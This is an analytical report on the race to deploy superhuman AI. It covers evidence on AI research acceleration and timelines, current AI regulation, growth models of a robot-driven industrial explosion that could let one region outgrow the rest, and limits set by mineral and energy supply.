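# Coordinating AI developers and states to prevent fast, unrestricted deployment of superhuman AI

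## What unrestricted deployment of superhuman AI means, and where things stand

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, no developer has shown such a system. The best current models beat specialists at some work, especially programming and mathematics, but do poorly at some tasks that competent professionals find routine. The owner of a superhuman system could run as many copies of it as the available computers allowed.

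Training, releasing and deploying a superhuman AI are separate steps. Training produces a large file of numbers on the developer's own machines. The developer may then release the model by selling access to it or publishing the file for anyone to run. Deploying the model means putting it to work, which could involve answering customers' questions, or directing research, operating factories and planning military campaigns. Deployment does not require release. Staff at Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, already use internal models in their research on new ones. Unrestricted deployment means using AI in research, industry and the military without binding limits on its capability, speed of use or physical expansion. A company or a ministry could do all of that without ever giving the public access.

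The central worry is that uneven restraint could favor whoever holds back least. Suppose most of the world's regions agreed to hold back superhuman AI and did so, but one region did not. That region could use its systems to improve themselves and expand its industry, and its economy and armed forces might outgrow everyone else's. The others would have fallen behind and gained little safety, since any danger from the unrestricted systems would reach them anyway. Every government and company can foresee this, so each has a reason to hurry, even those that would rather go slowly. How serious the worry is depends a good deal on how fast such growth could be, which has to be estimated from growth models and physical limits.

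This growth comes in two forms. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. It happens mostly in software, on existing computers, and each cycle might take weeks or months. Better AI finds improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress could speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger. An industrial explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in physical output, once AI and robots can build more robots, factories and power plants. It requires copper, electricity and construction time. A country could have recursive self-improvement for years without much of an industrial explosion, and nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about recursive self-improvement.

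An American official who speaks of "Super Intelligence" may now mean AI in general, though the industry still uses "superintelligence" in its stronger sense. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence", without narrowing what the term covers. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order takes its definition from existing US law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes systems as simple as a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump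 orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Usage is still mixed. Giella found that a Department of Energy announcement about Super Intelligence listed twelve projects, half of them with "AI" in their names, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

### How near it is

The most widely used yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length. In simplified form the curve is

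p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon: the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on 20 November 2026, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

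A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human would need for it. The AI usually finishes several times faster, so the figure does not mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours. Solving a thousand one-hour problems also does not count as a thousand-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human testers to new hires or freelancers, who are good at their trade but know nothing about the project in hand, so a model with this horizon cannot do everything an experienced employee does in 27 hours. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can usually score the result.

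The trend itself looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons are much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

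The trend's implications for recursive self-improvement are less clear, because research takes judgment as well as execution. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This fits how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

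METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence, drawn from unusually deep access to the company's internal information. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

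Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. AI capability grows through more computing and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double its pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and exactly three times if the two had contributed equally before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Under a simple model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. After also accounting for easy discoveries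 being made first, Cotra estimates that the labour factor is about ten today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

That agreement is suggestive, though the equal weighting is an assumption and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR (2026) had been more restrained about Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it examined in September. It called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

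The best-known forecast built on this evidence comes from the AI Futures Project, a group known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is superhuman AI in the sense used above, would arrive before 2028.

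They start from METR's assessment, which they calculate implies that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, that pace had less than a 4 percent chance of arriving by November under even their most aggressive model. So they estimated the date in several other ways. Extrapolating the recent growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 speedup, the median date moved earlier, to February 2027. It moved later again when they also required a slower pace in May.

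The agreement of several methods to within about eighteen months is weaker confirmation than it looks, because so much of the input comes from Anthropic and an error in METR's estimate would carry through the analysis. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published in a hurry and do not know why their earlier model failed. They have also erred in the other direction, by forecasting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. That is still a respectable result for such a specific forecast.

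*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers data for the sceptical case. It compares the time horizons that benchmark trends predict with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in real work inside those companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models in September, Naam reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, against internal figures that work out at about twelve minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The internal figures were also growing far more slowly than the forecasts require. Naam argues that the gap arises because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which are the tasks AI is best at, while real research is full of tasks that can't be marked this way.

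The twelve-minute figure depends heavily on requiring 80 percent success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported from the same OpenAI data that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If both figures describe the same pool of work, they are consistent with agents succeeding half the time on tasks of a bit over two hours, about a tenth of METR's top figure. The gap is therefore real, and it is widest where reliability matters most. Agents at OpenAI complete many long tasks but still fail many short ones, including 75 percent of complex coding jobs on inference, the software that runs finished models. An automated research department would have to be much more reliable, or at least good at noticing its own failures.

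Naam's data leave out Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and fairly complains that it has not released the figures needed to check. Until it does, Naam's data and METR's finding could both be right. OpenAI's own plan falls between the two. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. On this evidence, 2027 is too confident a central estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI, but that date is still much too plausible for planners to treat as a remote possibility.

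### The rules in force

Of the three big jurisdictions, the European Union has the strongest binding law on the most capable models. Its AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

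The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments at the federal level. On the day Trump signed the order renaming AI, technology executives signed a separate accord after a White House summit (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force has also issued guidance on compliance. Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would go much further than any current federal law.

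China also has binding rules for AI, but they focus on content. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, hold providers responsible for what their services produce. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The European law similarly exempts military and national security uses, along with research and testing before a model reaches the market. These rules would therefore mostly not cover a developer in either place that kept its best model in-house and used it to design a successor, which is the central worry.

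## How one region's economy could outgrow the rest

Income per person in rich countries has long grown by about 2 percent a year, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. Growth stays slow partly because nobody can manufacture workers. A company can put its profits into more machines, but someone has to run them, and a factory with twice the machines and the same staff makes much less than twice the goods.

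AI could remove this limit in steps, first by taking over the work that people do at computers, then by directing people in physical work, and eventually by controlling robots that do the physical work themselves. Once robots can do every job involved in making more robots, including mining the metal, generating the power and building the factories, an economy can turn its output into workers. Those workers produce more output, which can be turned into still more workers, so the size of the human population no longer limits growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe this as labour becoming "accumulable", as machinery already is. They call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate.

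A simple model shows why the change is so large. In a textbook version of today's economy, output is proportional to K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23 percent. The next doubling costs twice as much and adds only another 23 percent, so investment by itself soon stops paying. If machines can do all the work, the labour term disappears and output depends on capital alone:

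Y = AK

K now includes the robots and the computers that run the AI. A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year, after replacing whatever has worn out. If the owners reinvest a share s of that output, capital grows by sAK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA

Output is proportional to K, so it grows at the same rate and doubles every 0.69/(sA) years. With A at 0.8, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about 10 months, one that reinvested half would double in 21 months, and one that reinvested a fifth would double in a little over four years.

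The 0.8 is roughly what Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates for American industry in the series *The AI industrial explosion* (2026). Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines them with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out to calculate how quickly the whole set of industries could copy itself if it needed no human labour and made nothing for consumers. Replacing the workers costs little, because a $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. Construction delays matter more. After allowing for them, and for costlier mining and energy, Binder gets a doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years, depending on how intensively the factories run.

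The estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is conservative in assuming no new technology beyond full automation. But full automation is itself an enormous assumption, and Binder concedes that economists who forecast slow growth may be right to doubt it. Yearly doubling could not begin at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. No large economy has come close to this pace, and even China's catch-up growth was only around 10 percent a year.

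### Stages and doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they present as a rough research note. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The process begins with AI directing human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them in real time, reorganise their factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output. *The industrial explosion*, a shorter forum version, predicts this gain within a few years. They multiply a factor of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs. They base the factor for workers on studies of how much productivity varies among people in the same job, and assume that everyone could match a worker three standard deviations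 above the average. The tenfold estimate looks high, because some of that gap must reflect strength and practised skill, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply, and because twice as many manual workers would need more tools.

The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate their initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which adds about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double, though running day and night under better management might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate considers a $100,000 humanoid robot that did the work of six labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. But rapid expansion would require new factories, which cost far more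 than time in existing ones, and this raises the second estimate to about a year. The appendix gives a more cautious conclusion than the main text, saying that initial doublings would take "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

After that, growth would speed up, because products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. When robots cost half as much, the same investment buys twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar compare cost data from other industries and guess that the cost of robots would halve after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the number of robots doubles once a year at first. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine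 months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in a little over five years, compared with about 38-fold at a constant rate.

The last stage Davidson and Hadshar describe is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build almost anything. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could double. This is a reasonable guess about what is physically possible, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to build such machines soon. The case for one region outgrowing the others does not depend on them.

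### What a head start is worth

Suppose a region with 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share, doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. If world output starts at 100, the region produces 50 after one year and the rest of the world produces 77. The region overtakes the rest of the world combined after about 20 months, and after two years it produces 100 against 80. After five years it produces 800 against 87, which is 90 percent of the world total.

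The result depends heavily on the doubling time and how long the rest of the world waits before following. In the last two columns below, the rest of the world begins to grow at the region's pace after one or two years, and the region's share then stays constant.

| Region's doubling time | Overtakes the rest after | Share after five years if nobody follows | Share if others follow after one year | Share if others follow after two years |
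|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 99.7% | 56% | 83% |
| 1 year | 20 months | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 62% | 31% | 39% |
| 4 years | 7.6 years | 41% | 28% | 31% |

If a region's output doubles every T years, a head start of H years multiplies its output relative to everyone else's by nearly 2^(H/T). A one-year head start therefore multiplies relative output by nearly four if output doubles every six months, but by less than 1.2 if it doubles every four years. Binder argues that a two-year head start with yearly doubling means four times the production of everything, including weapons. A slow first doubling would delay all of this and give other countries more time to notice.

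In the table the gap stops widening as soon as the others follow, because both sides then grow exponentially at the same rate. Tom Davidson asks what happens when growth itself speeds up in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Davidson's illustration uses the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster even with identical technology. Take two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40, growing at first by 30 and 20 percent a year. After two years they have 150 and 67. After three they have 600 and 100, and the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent although neither had a head start. The formula gives infinite output a few months later, which just means that something it leaves out would have to intervene.

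Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the United States, with 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all the other countries. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that. Davidson thinks America alone might reach about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, so the multiplier has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent of world output. A single historical case is weak evidence for such a large increase.

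No country is self-sufficient, either. Advanced chips need materials, know-how and equipment from many places, including lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. If output doubled every year, a threefold loss would take about 19 months to make up. A government might well accept that loss in exchange for lasting dominance, but rivals would have those months to respond.

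Davidson finds imitation the hardest objection to answer, and it probably is. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the countries they were catching up with. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques developed by American firms. Davidson also expects the leading country's own companies to spread the technology, because American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are abroad. An American system might direct workers in a German plant to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Leading in AI would then not guarantee leading in industry, and Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian states could lose the AI race but win the industrial one. Davidson tentatively concludes that the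 leading country could outgrow the world only through a concerted national effort to stop its technology from spreading, at considerable cost to its own companies. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its existing export controls on AI chips.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, doubts that secrets would keep leaking. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employees would know anything worth stealing, and a more advanced AI could defend its own networks. This is plausible for software if security is good, but less so for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

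A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the rest of the world's in nine months, before rivals caught up. Davidson thinks this is unlikely unless AI first brings about very rapid technological progress.

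In most of these scenarios, rivals want the technology and have to copy it. Countries that had chosen to hold back might already know how to build it, so one region's head start would depend on how soon the others noticed and how quickly they could build factories.

### Why many economists expect much less

Most economists who have studied AI expect it to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Their main argument, known as the weak-links argument, is that production involves many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest ones limit total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, a scarce input can cap output however plentiful the others become.

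Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work this out for an extreme case. Suppose tasks that account for a share x of total costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income. Under these assumptions, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by just 18 percent.

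That figure rests on the strong assumption that nothing else changes, which leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50 percent. That is still far from explosive growth because, without capable robots, AI that can only think would make a country richer but wouldn't let it build its own workforce.

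Estimates differ more sharply over what happens when robots can do nearly everything. With 5 percent of tasks left to humans, output can rise about 3.6-fold under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Binder puts the increase at 20-fold, because the workers freed from the other 95 percent could all help with what remains. Erdil and Besiroglu also let people and equipment move, and with σ at 0.5 they get a hundredfold rise when a tenth of tasks can't be automated. Even when a quarter can't be and σ is only a third, output rises eightfold. The result therefore depends heavily on how easily people can switch jobs and on which jobs remain. Jones and Tonetti list running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building among the work likely to stay human for decades. A shortage of electricians might slow the construction of robot factories, though a shortage of teachers would have little effect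 on it.

In their full simulations, Jones and Tonetti let workers move and automation speed up research, but growth still accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must always stay with people. Once every task is automated, their model reduces to the Y = AK form above and growth explodes. They therefore agree with Binder about the effect of full automation but disagree about when it might happen.

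Their evidence on timing comes from the past, including estimates by ChatGPT of which tasks industries had automated in which years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model treats AI much like earlier machinery. Companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back, but in the model new ideas arrive untargeted. The model also leaves out recursive self-improvement and a stock of digital workers that investment can enlarge. These omissions are real, but Coey admits to having no better model, so nobody yet knows how much they would change the dates.

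GDP may be the wrong measure for comparing countries. When machines make goods very cheaply, spending shifts towards whatever machines cannot provide, and measured growth slows even as factories and power plants multiply. A country with modest GDP growth could still be building far more drones than its neighbours. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) looks instead at the expansion of manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure.

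Slow adoption could also hold back growth. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that their argument requires technology to replace labour as a whole, which computers never did. Yet even capable AI can take a long time to displace people. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which automation is rapid at first, but a long tail of tasks stays with humans because they remain cheaper at them. In the model, growth still becomes explosive in the long run if capital can accumulate. Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty over when the technology will arrive,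 but such a delay could matter more for the balance between regions. If it affected all regions equally, their shares of the economy would not change, but slow adoption in the leading region would give the others time to catch up.

Demand might eventually limit growth, and one commenter on Binder's series asks who would be buying a car every other day, but there would be plenty of buyers for quite a while. By Binder's estimate, bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and world output in the two-region example has not quite reached that level after five years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, likewise expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could do most manual work at a fraction of a worker's cost. A region that refused to export to protect its technology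 would meet its own households' demand sooner, but governments also buy goods, and an arms race puts no natural limit on how much they buy.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. They still put the overall chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, assuming AI that can do most human work arrives. Several obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent such growth can together be likely to prevent it, and growth models have never been tested in conditions like these.

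### Whether regulation could prevent it

Governments could also block such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, partly because advanced AI needs so much computing that it is hard to hide. They suggest that a government could restrict very large training runs, perhaps those above 10^27 arithmetic operations. It could also forbid AI in certain kinds of work, which would deliberately create a bottleneck, or use copyright law to withhold training data.

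Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rules would have to hold for decades over a very large, possibly global, area. If one American state banned the robots, Binder argues, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, while the potential profits kept growing. Better software makes enforcement harder. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If that continued for ten years, a training run that now needs 10^27 operations would need somewhere between 10^23 and 5 × 10^24. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it, and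 they rate regulation "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

The obstacle they describe is real, but they ask whether rules could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades, which is a demanding test. They accept that rules might delay faster growth. An agreement meant to provide five or ten years for safety work would have to withstand much less pressure. It would also need to bind only the regions able to build such an economy, though more regions would be able to as costs fell.

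Their historical example is also weaker than it looks. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers defeated both bans. England was trying to keep a technology from countries that wanted it, which is different from several countries agreeing not to use one. If anything, the example suggests that one region could not stay ahead for long, since that depends on keeping its methods at home. It is less reassuring about a region that already has its own AI industry and keeps going while the others hold back, because the others would first have to decide to follow.

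## How far raw materials and energy would slow such growth

Robots that build more robots would end the shortage of workers, but they would still need copper, lithium and electricity, all of which the Y = AK model leaves out. These inputs could slow growth in three ways. The Earth might hold too little of something. Mines, refineries and power plants might take too long to build. Or the deposits, and the plants that process them, might be in another country. Arguments about resources often treat these as one problem, but a country can run short of copper even when the Earth has plenty, because new mines take years to build or because another country controls the supply.

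### How much is in the ground

The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in the Earth's crust that someone could extract economically now or in the future. Reserves are the part worth extracting at the time of the estimate. They rise and fall with prices, technology and the amount of drilling, and USGS compares them to a "working inventory". In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million metric tons. Miners have since produced about 712 million tons, yet reserves now stand at 980 million.

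The table covers four materials that a robot economy would use heavily or that would be hard to replace: copper for wiring and motors, rare earths for the magnets in compact motors, lithium for batteries, and gallium for specialised chips. The output and reserve figures are for 2025 and come from the USGS summaries *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). The refining shares for copper and lithium come from the Bank of Finland bulletin *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (BOFIT, 2026), and the share for rare earths comes from the International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

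| Material | Output (tons) | Reserves (tons) | Reserves ÷ output | Largest miner | Largest refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 million | 980 million | 43 years | Chile, 23% | China, 47% |
| Rare earths | 390,000 | over 85 million | over 200 years | China, 69% | China, 85% |
| Lithium | 290,000 | 37 million | 128 years | Australia, 32% | China, 74% |
| Gallium | 900 | no estimate | – | by-product of bauxite | China, 99% |

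The figure for China's rare earth mining is an official quota that excludes undocumented production. China's share is 59 percent by the IEA's count.

Today's copper reserves would last 43 years at the current rate of mining. If an industrial explosion doubled mine output every year, with 46 million tons in the first year and 92 million in the second, they would run out during the fifth year. Flanagan also puts identified resources at 1.5 billion tons and undiscovered resources at an estimated 3.5 billion. All 5 billion tons together would last only into the seventh year. The stock would therefore allow the whole world several doublings before it ran short, and even a fivefold error in the estimate would change the date by only about two years.

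*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a much bigger expansion, in which solar plants generate 3.6 billion megawatts, about a thousand times the world's average electricity output today. At 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt, this would take 20 billion tons, four times the total USGS estimate. The paper argues that refiners could use lower-grade material, since copper makes up about 0.006 percent of the continental crust, and that better technology would need less copper or none. It adds that it is hard to find any case in history where people used up all of a valuable mineral.

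The historical point is sound, but the crust is a poor replacement for ore. Copper makes up 0.006 percent of the crust, so a ton of it is spread through nearly 17,000 tons of rock, compared with around 200 tons of typical ore today. Most of the copper in ordinary rock also sits inside the crystals of other minerals, so crushing the rock would not free it. Robots might eventually make extracting it affordable, but each ton would still take far more energy and machinery while the economy needed both for other things.

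### How fast supply could grow

S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) puts the average time from discovering a copper deposit to producing copper at 17.5 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 100,000-fold in that time. If the average held, deposits discovered after an industrial explosion began would start producing too late to contribute to it.

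The average probably wouldn't hold, because people cause much of the delay. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 mining projects of all kinds. The 203 working mines had taken 14 years on average to open, while the 29 that had yet to open were on course to take nearly 30. Permit problems were the main reason for recent delays. The Resolution copper mine in Arizona, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred, may open in the mid-2030s, about 40 years after its discovery. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold mine four months after issuing it, because of protests about a nearby water source.

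Lead times also seem to have become much longer. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Some of that increase may come from how the sample was chosen. The 2026 version covers mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s must have done so within about ten years of discovery.

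The fastest cases are a better guide to what a determined region could do. One mine in an S&P Global sample of 127 took six years to develop. International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper*, which reports on a different S&P sample of 268 mines, gives an average of 24 years, with about 10 in Laos and 29 in the United States. Discovery, exploration and feasibility studies usually take almost 12 of those 24 years. AI could shorten these stages considerably by analysing old survey data and choosing better places to drill, and robots could run many drilling rigs at once. A government that put growth ahead of local objections could also issue permits in weeks. AI would be much less help to a government that had to persuade the local population or win in court.

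Much of the exploration is already done. S&P Global counts 263 major copper deposits discovered since 1990. Of these, 165 have never produced anything, and only 17 of those 165 are under construction or close to opening. A region trying to grow quickly would start with the other 148 and with expansions at existing mines, which already have roads and power lines.

Building the mine is harder to speed up. Explorers now drill to an average depth of about 600 metres, nearly 50 percent deeper than in 2010, and ore grades have generally fallen, so each ton of copper takes more digging and more power. The Resolution deposit is a kilometre down. Opening a mine means sinking shafts or stripping away the overlying rock and waiting for concrete to set, and acid can take months to dissolve copper out of a heap of ore. More machines would speed up some of this, but only a limited number fit in one shaft.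 If these steps took three years, the rest of an economy that doubled every year could grow eightfold before the mine opened.

Lithium gives some idea of how fast supply can grow under good conditions. Jaskula reports that output outside the United States rose by 31 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in about two and a half years. Mali's output rose from 770 tons to 9,400 in one year after two new operations opened. But investors had made many of the decisions behind this growth years earlier, during a boom when lithium carbonate cost seven times as much. Prices then collapsed, and companies specializing in lithium cut their investment by about 40 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Copper mine output, by contrast, stayed at about 23 million tons in 2025 even though the American price reached a record high.

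The IEA expects that, even in an ordinary economy, existing and planned copper mines will fall 25 percent short of demand in 2035. It forecasts that copper demand will grow by about 7 million tons by 2040, whereas a single doubling of mine output would require another 23 million.

Refining is a separate problem, and it is more serious for some metals than others. Copper ore is scarcer than smelting capacity. Smelters outside China run at less than 70 percent of capacity, and the benchmark fee for smelting a ton of copper ore fell to zero in 2026 because smelters were competing for too little ore. For rare earths, refining capacity is short. The IEA expects that by 2035, countries other than the dominant supplier will be able to refine only about two-thirds of the rare earths they mine, and their planned magnet production amounts to only a third.

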